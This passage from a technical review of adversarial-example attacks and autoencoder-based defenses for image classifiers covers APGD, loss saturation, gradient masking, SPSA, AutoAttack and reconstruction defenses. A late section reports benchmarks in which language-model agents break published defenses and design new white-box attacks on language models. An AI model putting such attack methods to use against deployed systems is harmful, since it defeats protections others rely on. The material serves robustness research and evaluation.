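3. Halve it if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.
4. After halving, return to the best point found so far.

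Each update also includes momentum, which carries over part of the previous move. If we ignore momentum, the method solves the two-pixel example. It cycles with step sizes of 2 and 1, but after the second halving, four steps of 0.5 take it from the clean input to the best corner.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 defended models. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was small, with accuracy at 54.0% under APGD and 54.8% under the fixed-step version that most often did best.

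### Saturated losses and the margin loss

A classifier's raw scores are called logits, written z. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j). For an image with true class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, summed over the wrong classes i.

Every term in the gradient is multiplied by the probability of a wrong answer, so the gradient almost vanishes when the network gives the right answer a probability near 1. PGD for an ℓ∞ budget uses only the signs of the gradient entries, so it can still use a small gradient. But a computer rounds extremely small numbers to zero, and PGD does not change a pixel whose gradient entry is zero.

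Suppose the true class's logit exceeds that of the only serious alternative by 12. The alternative's probability is about 6 in a million, and PGD works. Multiplying all logits by 10 doesn't change any of the classifier's decisions, but it lowers the alternative's probability to about 10⁻⁵², which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent. PGD then fails, although the network is no more robust than before. Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 defense by Atzmon and colleagues, where the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective.

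The usual remedy is the margin loss, which compares the logits directly:

margin loss = max over wrong classes i of z_i − z_y.

The Carlini–Wagner loss is the largest incorrect-class logit minus the correct-class logit, so it is positive when the classifier is wrong and negative when it is right. Its gradient is the difference between the two logit gradients, with no probability factor to shrink it. On the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, this loss did not beat cross-entropy, presumably because those networks do not saturate.

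The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, which cancels the scale, and call the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. On individual models, attacks with the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than attacks with DLR, and never more than 5 points lower.

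The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. With the same fixed-step attack, replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss reduced average accuracy from 54.8% to 50.4%, about five times the reduction from APGD's adaptive steps.

### Rugged surfaces and gradient masking

A gradient describes the loss only very close to a point. Suppose the loss along one direction is a + 0.05 sin(100a), for a between 0 and 1. It rises by about 1 overall, with a ripple that never changes it by more than 0.05. But the slope, 1 + 5 cos(100a), is negative at about 44% of points, so PGD with very small steps gets stuck on the first crest. The average slope between any two points 0.4 apart is between 0.75 and 1.25, because the ripple has little effect over that distance.

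Saturation and ruggedness can both produce gradient masking, in which harmful perturbations exist but the gradients do not help an attacker find them. A network can learn to mask its gradients, as the single-step-trained networks in the previous section did. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases in which the design of the defense causes the masking. It distinguishes three kinds:

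- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for instance because the defense rounds pixel values.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defense is random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a defense that repeatedly feeds a network's output back into it.

Seven of nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 relied on one of these effects. The paper's attacks defeated six of them completely and one partially. Its techniques included BPDA, which substitutes a simpler function's gradient, and EOT, which averages gradients over random runs.

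### SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients

If gradients are the problem, an attacker can do without them. Uesato and colleagues used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a general optimization method from 1992, to minimize the true class's lead over the best wrong class. One iteration works like this:

1. Draw n random vectors v, in which every entry is +1 or −1.
2. For each v, evaluate the loss at x + δv and x − δv, where δ is a small fixed distance.
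3. Divide the difference between the two losses by 2δ, and multiply the result by v.
4. Average the n results to get an estimated gradient, and take a step with it.
5. Project back into the budget, as in PGD.

The difference in step 3 mixes the effects of all pixels. Multiplying it by v gives each pixel's own effect plus contributions from the other pixels, which have random signs and cancel out on average. Probing the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image one at a time would take 6,144 evaluations per gradient, whereas SPSA gets a noisy estimate from two. Because δ is a finite distance, SPSA can also step over small ripples that would trap PGD.

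SPSA took up to about 1.6 million evaluations per image at the settings Uesato and colleagues used, with 8,192 vectors per iteration and up to 100 iterations. Using fewer vectors can make an undefended network look somewhat robust. On an undefended ImageNet classifier at ε = 2/255, accuracy under attack was 29% with 256 vectors per iteration, 2% with 2,048 and 0% with 8,192.

SPSA worked well against defenses that block gradients. With JPEG compression in front of an ImageNet classifier, PGD perturbations computed on the classifier alone left 15% accuracy at ε = 2/255, while SPSA run on the whole system left 0%.

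Uesato and colleagues then used SPSA to look for hidden masking in a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD perturbations. At ε = 8/255, accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA found perturbations that PGD had missed on only 0.2% of images, about two of the 1,000 tested, and the two attacks reached similar margins on almost every image. This is evidence against a rugged loss surface on this network, but the researchers call it "far from conclusive" because SPSA might miss the same perturbations as PGD.

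### Perturbations transferred from another network

PGD's advantage over FGSM can disappear when the attacker computes the perturbation on one network and uses it against another. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained networks with perturbations from several sources. The table gives the target's accuracy, with 40 PGD steps on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10:

| Target and source of the perturbation | FGSM | PGD |
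|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 (0-to-1 scale): the target itself | 95.6% | 93.2% |
| an independently trained copy | 96.8% | 96.0% |
| a different architecture | 95.4% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 (0-to-255 scale): the target itself | 56.1% | 50.0% |
| an independently trained copy | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| a copy without adversarial training | 85.6% | 86.0% |

PGD does better when the source network is the target or a close copy of it. On MNIST, when the source has a different architecture from the target, FGSM does better by one percentage point, or 100 of the 10,000 test images. That difference is too large to be due to chance, although it comes from a single source network. The 0.4-point difference in the last row could easily be due to chance.

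A likely explanation is that PGD fits its perturbation to details of the source network that the target doesn't share. In the two-pixel example, suppose the target's loss is a + 0.1b, which has the same gradient at the clean input as the source's loss but lacks the term −2ab. FGSM on the source gives (1, 1), and PGD gives (1, −1), which exploits that term. On the target, FGSM's perturbation gives a loss of 1.1 and PGD's only 0.9, so the extra steps raised the source's loss but lowered the target's. Uesato and colleagues note more generally that even a perfect attack on the source might not fool the target unless the two networks are similar.

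The margin loss can also transfer poorly. On CIFAR-10, it was nearly as effective as cross-entropy when Mądry and colleagues attacked the target directly. When they transferred attacks from the independently trained copy, the target's accuracy was 78.7% with the margin loss and 64.2% with cross-entropy. This may be because the margin-loss attack stops soon after the source network misclassifies the image, so a small difference in the target is enough to make it fail. On MNIST, a version that kept pushing towards a confident wrong answer lowered accuracy under transferred attacks from 97.0% to 96.4%.

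For transfer attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend high-confidence perturbations and a source network as similar to the target as possible. They also suggest perturbations that fool several source networks at once. Attackers use momentum to improve transfer too, reasoning that directions that persist over many steps are less likely to be specific to the source.

An oblivious attack on an autoencoder defense is a transfer attack from the bare classifier to the defended system. PGD may therefore not be the stronger attack in such a test, even though it is stronger on the bare classifier.

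### AutoAttack

Since different attacks fail for different reasons, Croce and Hein combined four of them into a standard test called AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to tune:

- APGD with cross-entropy.
- APGD with the DLR loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, also with nine target classes.
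- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's output scores, with 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as safe only if it survives all of them. The three gradient-based attacks use 100 iterations per run. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower accuracy than the model's original paper reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the remaining model, it came within 0.03 points of the reported accuracy.

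These five models, which include three other CIFAR-10 defenses and the two networks of Mądry and colleagues, show why one attack is not enough. All figures are accuracies in percent:

| Model | Clean | Originally reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.5 | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
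| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 43.2 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Xiao and colleagues (2020), CIFAR-10 | 79.3 | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.5 | 89.6 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 |

In the first row, attacking with cross-entropy alone gives an accuracy of 89.5% for a network whose true robust accuracy is zero. In the third, Square Attack, which uses random search, beats every gradient-based attack, a clear sign of gradient masking. Even the adversarially trained MNIST network shows slight masking, since its accuracy is 88.6% under Square Attack and 90.6% under the best gradient-based attack. Square Attack did at least as well as the other attacks on all nine MNIST models, so PGD on MNIST probably overstates robustness by a few points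 even for good defenses.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test rather than the strongest possible attack. An attack's success also depends on its implementation. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues compared more than 100 attack implementations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models and found that only a few outperformed all the rest.

### Sanity checks, and what they can't prove

Several relationships must hold if an attack is close to the worst case. An evaluator can check them without knowing how the defense works:

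- Accuracy should never rise with ε, and should fall to chance or below once ε is large enough.
- PGD should do at least as well as FGSM at the same ε, when the attacker computes both on the system under test. If it doesn't, plotting the loss at each step may show that the step size is too large.
- White-box attacks should beat transferred and gradient-free ones. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing image by image, because averages can hide images on which only the weaker attack succeeds.
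- Random sampling within the budget should not find harmful perturbations that PGD misses. They suggest a few hundred thousand samples for each of about a hundred images.

At a budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale (127.5 on the 0-to-255 scale), an attacker can replace every image with the same grey square, so accuracy can't exceed 10% with ten equally common classes. A deterministic autoencoder can't raise this limit, because it produces the same output each time it receives the grey square. If the reconstruction is random, the limit still holds on average, because the classifier's answers don't depend on the original image. If PGD leaves accuracy above 10% at this budget, submitting the grey square is a stronger attack and needs no gradients.

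Suspicion is often justified at lower budgets too. Carlini and colleagues note that on CIFAR-10, noise with an ε of 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale makes most images unrecognizable.

Failing one of these checks means the attack needs work, but passing them all doesn't show that the defense is sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examined a defense that adds random noise to a network's weights. The defense had passed all five tests for masking from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which overlap heavily with the list above. On 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 4/255, an adversarially trained network without the noise had 50.9% accuracy under 10-step PGD. Adding noise appeared to raise this to 60.6%, but only because it made ordinary PGD less effective. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 random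 runs, accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made the network less robust.

### Can AI agents write the attack?

Adapting an attack to a particular defense takes expert work, which is one reason many published defenses have never been tested independently. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures whether language models can do this work. The benchmark contains 51 defense implementations from 46 research papers, plus 24 simplified defenses from a course on evaluating robustness. An agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and must perturb the images within the usual budgets. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy falls below half its clean value.

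Their agent worked in four stages, much as a human expert would. The table shows how many of the 51 research defenses passed each stage with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on this set:

| Stage | Defenses |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier on an image | 31 |
| Make the whole computation differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Extend it to a successful PGD attack | 11 |

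Most failures at the second stage involved a component with no obvious differentiable substitute. In one case, the model made up a gradient from the sum of the pixels, which is nonzero but useless to an attacker. When a defense had obfuscated gradients, the model never found the right fix. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version did not contain.

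Results improved within months. In the July 2025 version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defenses and 79% of the simplified ones, while an ensemble of agents broke 37% and 87%, respectively (Carlini, Debenedetti et al., 2025). Coding agents have become much more capable since then, so these figures are best read as a lower bound on what agents can do now. A successful attack in the benchmark doesn't prove that the original defense fails, since some implementations are simplified or use poorly chosen settings.

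Agents have since started to design new attack algorithms as well as adapt existing ones. In *Claudini* (2026), agents proposed, tested and refined white-box attacks on language models, and the resulting algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

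## How is an autoencoder meant to remove an adversarial perturbation?

A reconstruction-based defense succeeds if the reconstruction r(x + δ) of an attacked image is close enough to the clean image x for the classifier g to label it correctly. The defender does not have x, so the method relies on what natural images have in common.

### Encoder, bottleneck and decoder

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. In the simplest version, each half is a single layer. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, write it in essentially this form:

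h = s(W₁x + b₁),  r(x) = s(W₂h + b₂).

Here h is the code, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and s is a fixed nonlinear function.

Practical autoencoders have more layers. *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction* (Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal, 2018) uses layers of 784, 256, 128, 64, 128, 256 and 784 units for MNIST digits. The decoder receives only the 64 numbers from the narrowest layer, called the bottleneck.

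Without a constraint, an autoencoder could learn to copy its input exactly, which *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) calls useless. In a defense, an exact copy would preserve the perturbation. A narrow bottleneck or noise added during training prevents copying. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder that Meng and Chen built for MagNet has no pooling layers and three channels throughout its hidden layers, so its code is as large as the image and only the training noise prevents copying.

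### Four training losses

The defender's choice of loss determines what the autoencoder learns to remove. In the table, n is random Gaussian noise, δ is a perturbation from a known attack, and g_l is the output of layer l of the classifier. Training minimizes the average loss over many images.

| Training method | Loss for one image | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reconstruction | ‖r(x) − x‖² | clean images |
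| Gaussian denoising | ‖r(x + n) − x‖² | clean images and a noise level |
| Attacked to clean | ‖r(x + δ) − x‖² + ‖r(x) − x‖² | clean images and an attack |
| Classifier-guided | ‖g_l(r(x + δ)) − g_l(x)‖₁ | clean images, an attack and the classifier |

With plain reconstruction, the autoencoder sees no perturbations during training, so removing them depends entirely on the bottleneck. Gaussian denoising trains it to remove every kind of noise equally. Training it to map attacked images to clean ones targets adversarial perturbations more specifically, and the second term in the loss for that mapping trains it to leave clean images unchanged. Sahay and colleagues used 60,000 clean digits and 60,000 that they had attacked with FGSM at ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale.

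In Gu and Rigazio's experiments, training the autoencoder on attacked images worked somewhat better than training it to remove Gaussian noise. When the perturbations were computed on the classifier alone, one small network's error rate was 2.3% after training on attacked images and 5.0% after training on Gaussian noise. However, an autoencoder trained on attacked images may learn patterns specific to one attack.

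The first three losses all compare pixels, and a small pixel error does not guarantee a correct answer. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, attacked ImageNet images with ε = 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. A denoiser trained on pixel error reduced the average distance from the clean image from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy was 13.8%, compared with 14.4% without the denoiser. The remaining error grew from layer to layer inside the classifier, and near the output it was almost as large as if there had been no denoising. (The paper abbreviates "pixel guided denoiser" as PGD, which has nothing to do with projected gradient descent.)

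Liao and colleagues' high-level guided denoiser therefore uses the fourth loss, which compares either the classifier's last convolutional features or its logits for the clean and denoised images. The classifier's weights stay frozen. A third version minimizes the classification loss, which requires true labels. For training, they made 210,000 attacked images from 30,000 originals, using FGSM and iterative attacks of up to eight steps.

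The logit-guided denoiser's output differs more from the clean image in pixel values than the attacked image does, so the denoiser does not restore the original. Liao and colleagues conclude that it partly removes the perturbation and partly adds a helpful perturbation of its own. Its success is therefore weak evidence for the usual explanation of why reconstruction should work.

### The manifold hypothesis

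Almost every possible setting of 784 pixels looks like static. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images lie on or near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Moving along the surface might change a digit's slant or thickness, while moving off it produces images that no one would write. The usual explanation is that an adversarial perturbation pushes the image off the surface, into a region where the classifier had no training examples, and reconstruction moves it back to a nearby point on the surface.

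Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, give this picture some mathematical support. They proved that the best possible Gaussian denoiser, for small noise of standard deviation σ, is

r(x) ≈ x + σ² ∇log p(x),

where p is the probability density of the training data. The gradient points towards more probable images, so the denoiser moves every input uphill in probability. The result assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent the ideal function. The gradient is also zero at local minima of the density, as *Representation Learning* (2012) notes, so an input at a low point exactly between two clusters of images could come back unchanged.

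There is also some direct evidence that attacked images are improbable. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained PixelCNN, a model that assigns a probability to any image, on clean CIFAR-10 images. With each of several attacks at ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, the model gave lower probabilities to attacked images than to clean ones.

However, random noise of the same size also lowered the probability. A classifier with 92% accuracy on clean images still had 87% accuracy on the noisy ones, compared with 15% on FGSM images. Moving an image off the surface is therefore not enough to fool a classifier. The attacks also were not designed to keep the probability high, so the experiment can't show that every harmful perturbation moves an image off the surface.

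### A linear example

Suppose the surface is flat, and the autoencoder projects 784 pixels onto the 64-dimensional subspace that contains the natural images. Write the projection as a matrix P. Then

r(x + δ) = Px + Pδ = x + Pδ,

so the clean image comes back intact and the classifier receives whatever part of the perturbation lies inside the subspace. A random perturbation spreads its squared length evenly over all 784 dimensions. On average, 64/784 of it survives, or about 8%. Its ℓ2 length falls to the square root of that, about 29%. Changing every pixel by 0.3 at random gives a perturbation of length 8.4, and the projection reduces it to about 2.4.

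The projection leaves a perturbation that lies inside the 64 dimensions unchanged, because Pδ = δ. It preserves such a perturbation just as it would a natural difference between two images.

We can work out what this means for a linear classifier with weights w and an ℓ2 budget of ε. Without the autoencoder, the strongest attack points along w and shifts the score by ε‖w‖. Suppose w points in a random direction:

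- An attacker who ignores the autoencoder still pushes along w. The projection leaves 64/784 of the shift, about 8%.
- An attacker who knows P pushes along Pw instead. The shift is ε‖Pw‖, about 29% of the original.

The informed attack is therefore about 3.5 times as strong, although the projection still helps. But w may not point in a random direction. If a linear classifier starts from zero weights and learns by gradient descent, its final weights are a weighted sum of its training images. If those images lie exactly in the subspace, then so does w, and the projection provides no protection even against the attacker who ignores it. The defense can help only if the classifier is sensitive in directions where natural images do not vary.

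Real autoencoders are nonlinear, so the directions they preserve change from one image to another. In Sahay and colleagues' autoencoder, which has a 64-unit bottleneck, the mean squared error fell to 0.0049, which is a root-mean-square error of about 0.07 per pixel. That is about 28% of the training perturbation, which was 0.25 per pixel. The close match with the linear figure is a coincidence, because this error also includes detail that the autoencoder lost from clean images.

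A denoising autoencoder works more like a soft projection. If the data have a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s in some direction, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the best denoiser keeps a fraction s²/(s² + σ²) of any deviation from the average in that direction. With σ = 0.1, it keeps 99% where s = 1 and 1% where s = 0.01. It therefore needs no bottleneck to remove perturbations in directions where images hardly vary.

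### What would have to be true

Meng and Chen state two assumptions behind MagNet: that some function can measure an image's distance from the surface, and that another can move an image closer to the surface without visibly changing it. They accept that their good results might only mean that existing attacks were too weak. For accuracy to hold under every allowed perturbation, more has to be true:

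- Clean images must come through reconstruction with their labels intact.
- The autoencoder must find its way back to the surface from anywhere in the budget, including places where it had no training data.
- Every harmful perturbation must point mostly off the surface. One exception per image is enough for an attacker.
- The classifier must tolerate whatever error remains.

Even a perfect autoencoder is only guaranteed to remove perturbations up to a certain size. Suppose it always returns the nearest clean image, and clean images of different classes are at least a distance D apart. If the perturbation is shorter than D/2, the attacked image is still closer to its own class than to any other, so the reconstruction has the right label. Beyond D/2, the nearest clean image may belong to another class, and the autoencoder would then turn the attacked image into a clean image of the wrong class.

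### MagNet

Meng and Chen use detectors to reject images that seem too far from the surface. A reformer, which is an autoencoder trained only on unattacked images, then reconstructs the rest before they reach the classifier.

One kind of detector measures the reconstruction error ‖x − r(x)‖ and rejects the image if the error exceeds a threshold. On MNIST, the threshold was set so that each detector rejected at most 0.1% of clean validation images. Another kind compares the classifier's output probabilities before and after reconstruction, which should barely change for a clean image. This detector first divides the logits by a constant, because saturated probabilities would look the same before and after reconstruction.

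MagNet's detectors are meant to catch large perturbations, which cause large reconstruction errors, while its reformer can correct small perturbations. Intermediate perturbations are the hardest case. MagNet's reported accuracy counts an attacked image as a success if the system either rejects it or classifies it correctly, so it isn't directly comparable with accuracy figures for defenses that must classify every image.

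To make the system harder to attack, Meng and Chen also trained eight autoencoders and picked one at random at test time. The loss rewards each autoencoder for reconstructing images well and for differing from the average of the group:

Σ ‖x − rᵢ(x)‖² − α Σ ‖rᵢ(x) − r̄(x)‖²,

where r̄ is the average reconstruction and α = 0.2. The idea is that a perturbation designed for one autoencoder should fail on the other seven. It offers less protection if one perturbation can fool all eight.

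### Variational autoencoders: Defense-VAE and PuVAE

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the code, and the decoder receives a random sample from that distribution. The loss adds a penalty to the reconstruction error:

−E[log p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is small when the decoder can rebuild x from the code z. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from a standard normal distribution p(z), and minimizing it keeps codes in the region where the decoder was trained. Defenders hope that the code of an attacked image will also fall in that region.

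Li and Ji (2018), in *Defense-VAE*, train an autoencoder to reconstruct the clean image from an attacked one. They made 12 attacked versions of each training image, using three attacks with four settings each. The FGSM versions had ε between 0.25 and 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale. The defender can also retrain the classifier on the reconstructions, or train the autoencoder and classifier together by adding the classification loss.

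PuVAE, by Hwang, Park and colleagues (2019), in *PuVAE*, trains only on clean images and also gives the encoder and decoder a class label. At test time, the true label is unknown, so it works like this:

1. Reconstruct the input ten times, once under each possible label.
2. Measure the distance from the input to each reconstruction.
3. Pass the closest reconstruction to the classifier.

A third term in PuVAE's training loss penalizes reconstructions that a separate classifier assigns to the wrong class. If the KL term has a large weight, the decoder produces a typical member of the requested class almost regardless of the input. Step 3 then largely determines the final answer, so an attacker can focus on changing which reconstruction is closest.

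### Defense-GAN

Defense-GAN has no encoder. Samangouei and colleagues train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator G learns to turn random codes into images that a second network can't tell from real ones. To clean an image x, the defense searches for the code whose image is nearest:

minimize ‖G(z) − x‖² over z.

It takes L gradient steps from each of R random starting codes, typically with L = 200 and R = 10, and passes the best G(z) to the classifier. This resembles PGD with restarts, except that the defender runs it and updates the code instead of the pixels.

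A longer search finds a closer match, but this doesn't always improve accuracy. On MNIST, accuracy on clean images rose from 92.7% with 25 steps to 99.6% with 1,600. Under FGSM perturbations computed on a substitute network at ε = 0.3, accuracy peaked at 93.3% with 400 steps and fell to 90.8% with 1,600, because the generator began to reproduce parts of the perturbation. The search is also slow. Li and Ji report that their VAE is about 50 times faster, and Hwang and colleagues report that PuVAE is about 130 times faster.

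### PixelDefend

Song and colleagues look for the most probable image near the input instead of the nearest generated one:

maximize p(x*) subject to ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε_defend.

PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, and the product of the predicted probabilities is p, the probability of the whole image. Finding the exact maximum of p is intractable, and a standard gradient-based optimizer usually lowered the probability. PixelDefend therefore goes through the image one value at a time and picks the most probable value within ε_defend of the original value.

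If ε_defend is at least as large as the attacker's ε, the clean image is among the candidates, though it may not be the most probable. If ε_defend is too large, every input turns into the same most probable image. Song and colleagues set ε_defend to 16 for CIFAR-10 and 32 for Fashion-MNIST on the 0-to-255 scale. They thought the long chain of computations made end-to-end attacks impractical, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* later reported an attack that reduced the defense's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at ε = 0.031.

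*PurSAMERE* (2026) still divides the field into manifold-based methods, such as Defense-GAN, and density-based ones. Alain and Bengio's theorem suggests the two are closely related, since a denoising autoencoder also moves images towards higher density. Diffusion models take many such denoising steps in a row.

### Why reconstruction costs accuracy on clean images

Reconstruction changes clean images too, and the classifier then makes mistakes that it would not have made on the originals. The following figures come from Meng and Chen, Song and colleagues, and Liao and colleagues:

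| Defense | Dataset | Clean accuracy without defense | Clean accuracy with defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 90.6% | 86.8% |
| PixelDefend | Fashion-MNIST | 93% | 88% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 85% |
| Denoising autoencoder with bottleneck | ImageNet | 76.7% | 58.3% |
| U-Net denoiser, pixel loss | ImageNet | 76.7% | 75.3% |
| U-Net denoiser, logit-guided | ImageNet | 76.7% | 76.2% |

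A bottleneck loses detail, which matters more for photographs than for digits. The U-Net avoids most of this loss by using connections that carry fine detail around the bottleneck and by predicting the perturbation to subtract instead of redrawing the whole image. These connections may also let parts of the perturbation through.

Choosing the bottleneck's width involves a similar trade-off. Sahay and colleagues also trained classifiers directly on codes of different sizes. They found that codes with more than 80 dimensions kept too much of the perturbation, while codes with fewer than 40 lost features the classifier needed. In the linear example, their widest code, with 331 dimensions, would keep 65% of a random perturbation's length, and a 20-dimensional code would keep 16%.

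Denoising removes some image detail even without a bottleneck. The best denoiser under squared error returns an average of the clean images that could have produced the input, and averages are blurry. In the Gaussian example with σ = 0.1, a direction with a natural standard deviation of 0.05 keeps only 20% of its variation. If that direction distinguishes a shirt from a coat, the classifier loses useful information.

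Part of the drop in clean accuracy occurs because the classifier was trained on original images but has to classify reconstructions. Training it on reconstructions instead raised Defense-GAN's clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 83.7% to 91.5% at 200 search steps. MagNet's detectors cause a separate problem by rejecting some clean images.

A more basic difficulty is that an unusual clean image and an attacked ordinary one can have the same pixels. A deterministic autoencoder must give both the same reconstruction, so a stronger correction for attacks also changes more of the unusual clean images. Song and colleagues tried to limit this by leaving an image unchanged if PixelCNN assigned it a high enough probability. On CIFAR-10, with a classifier trained on FGSM images, this raised clean accuracy from about 88% to 90%. But they chose the probability threshold using knowledge of the attacks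 they expected, which a defender may not have.

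## Does accuracy hold as the budget grows if the attack ignores the autoencoder?

Accuracy often holds on small grey images when the attack ignores the autoencoder. In the most detailed measurements, by Waghela and colleagues, a classifier behind an autoencoder keeps 90.2% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.40 on the 0-to-1 scale, a budget at which PGD reduces the undefended classifier to 1.3%. Part of this apparent robustness comes from attacks that did not use their full budgets. On ImageNet, one autoencoder gave no protection against an attack that ignored it.

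### The VGG16 experiments

Waghela and colleagues trained VGG16, a convolutional classifier, on clean images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which they enlarged from 28×28 to 32×32 pixels. Their autoencoder adds Gaussian noise to the encoded image before decoding it. They trained it to turn attacked images back into the originals, with mean squared pixel error as the loss.

Both attacks are oblivious because they follow the gradient of the classifier's loss, and the autoencoder processes the adversarial images only afterward. Waghela and colleagues do not report the number of PGD steps, the step size, or the perturbation budget for the adversarial images in the training set.

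They also don't make clear how many autoencoders they trained. They write that training used both FGSM and PGD images, which suggests one model per dataset. But they plot separate training losses for the two attacks, and defended accuracy on clean MNIST images is 95.7% in the FGSM results and 92.0% in the PGD results. A single autoencoder and classifier should give nearly the same figure both times. Most likely, they trained one autoencoder for each combination of attack and dataset and used it at every test budget. In that case, they tested each autoencoder only on the type of attack it had been trained on.

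These are their PGD results, as percentages of test images classified correctly:

| ε (0 to 1) | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, defended | Fashion-MNIST, undefended | Fashion-MNIST, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3 | 92.0 | 96.0 | 70.5 |
| 0.05 | 61.4 | 93.4 | 31.5 | 71.1 |
| 0.10 | 17.3 | 93.2 | 29.5 | 70.2 |
| 0.15 | 4.2 | 93.0 | 29.5 | 70.1 |
| 0.20 | 1.8 | 91.2 | 29.4 | 70.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 91.1 | 29.5 | 70.3 |
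| 0.30 | 1.2 | 90.3 | 29.6 | 70.0 |
| 0.35 | 1.2 | 90.2 | 29.6 | 70.1 |
| 0.40 | 1.3 | 90.2 | 29.5 | 70.2 |

On MNIST, defended accuracy falls by less than two points over the whole range of budgets. On Fashion-MNIST it hardly changes, but it starts low because the autoencoder lowers accuracy on clean images by about 26 points.

The FGSM tests go up to ε = 1.0:

| ε (0 to 1) | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, defended | Fashion-MNIST, undefended | Fashion-MNIST, defended |
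|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1 | 95.7 | 90.8 | 74.8 |
| 0.1 | 90.8 | 93.7 | 47.5 | 70.6 |
| 0.2 | 82.5 | 93.1 | 37.7 | 65.8 |
| 0.3 | 72.8 | 92.0 | 29.5 | 66.5 |
| 0.4 | 57.5 | 89.5 | 24.4 | 66.5 |
| 0.5 | 41.4 | 87.0 | 18.9 | 65.6 |
| 0.6 | 26.2 | 86.1 | 14.1 | 67.0 |
| 0.7 | 16.1 | 86.3 | 9.6 | 68.7 |
| 0.8 | 9.9 | 87.9 | 7.0 | 69.9 |
| 0.9 | 7.1 | 75.3 | 5.0 | 71.8 |
| 1.0 | 5.3 | 35.7 | 4.4 | 46.1 |

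PGD is a much stronger attack than FGSM on the undefended MNIST classifier, but not when the autoencoder is added. At ε = 0.3, FGSM lowers defended MNIST accuracy by 3.7 points from its clean value, and PGD lowers it by 1.7. On Fashion-MNIST, the drops are 8.3 points for FGSM and 0.5 for PGD. This pattern would be expected if an oblivious attack behaves like a transfer attack. The comparison is rough because the two attacks were probably tested against different autoencoders.

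Waghela and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder preserves high accuracy even under large perturbations. They add that it has not yet been evaluated against adaptive attacks or the Carlini and Wagner attack.

### Did PGD use its whole budget?

On Fashion-MNIST, the PGD attack almost certainly did not make effective use of the larger budget. Undefended accuracy under PGD is 29.5% at both ε = 0.10 and ε = 0.40, while FGSM lowers it to 24.4% at ε = 0.40. PGD should do at least as well as FGSM on the same network. The two classifiers may differ, since their clean accuracies are 96.0% and 90.8%, but quadrupling the budget should have helped PGD on any undefended network.

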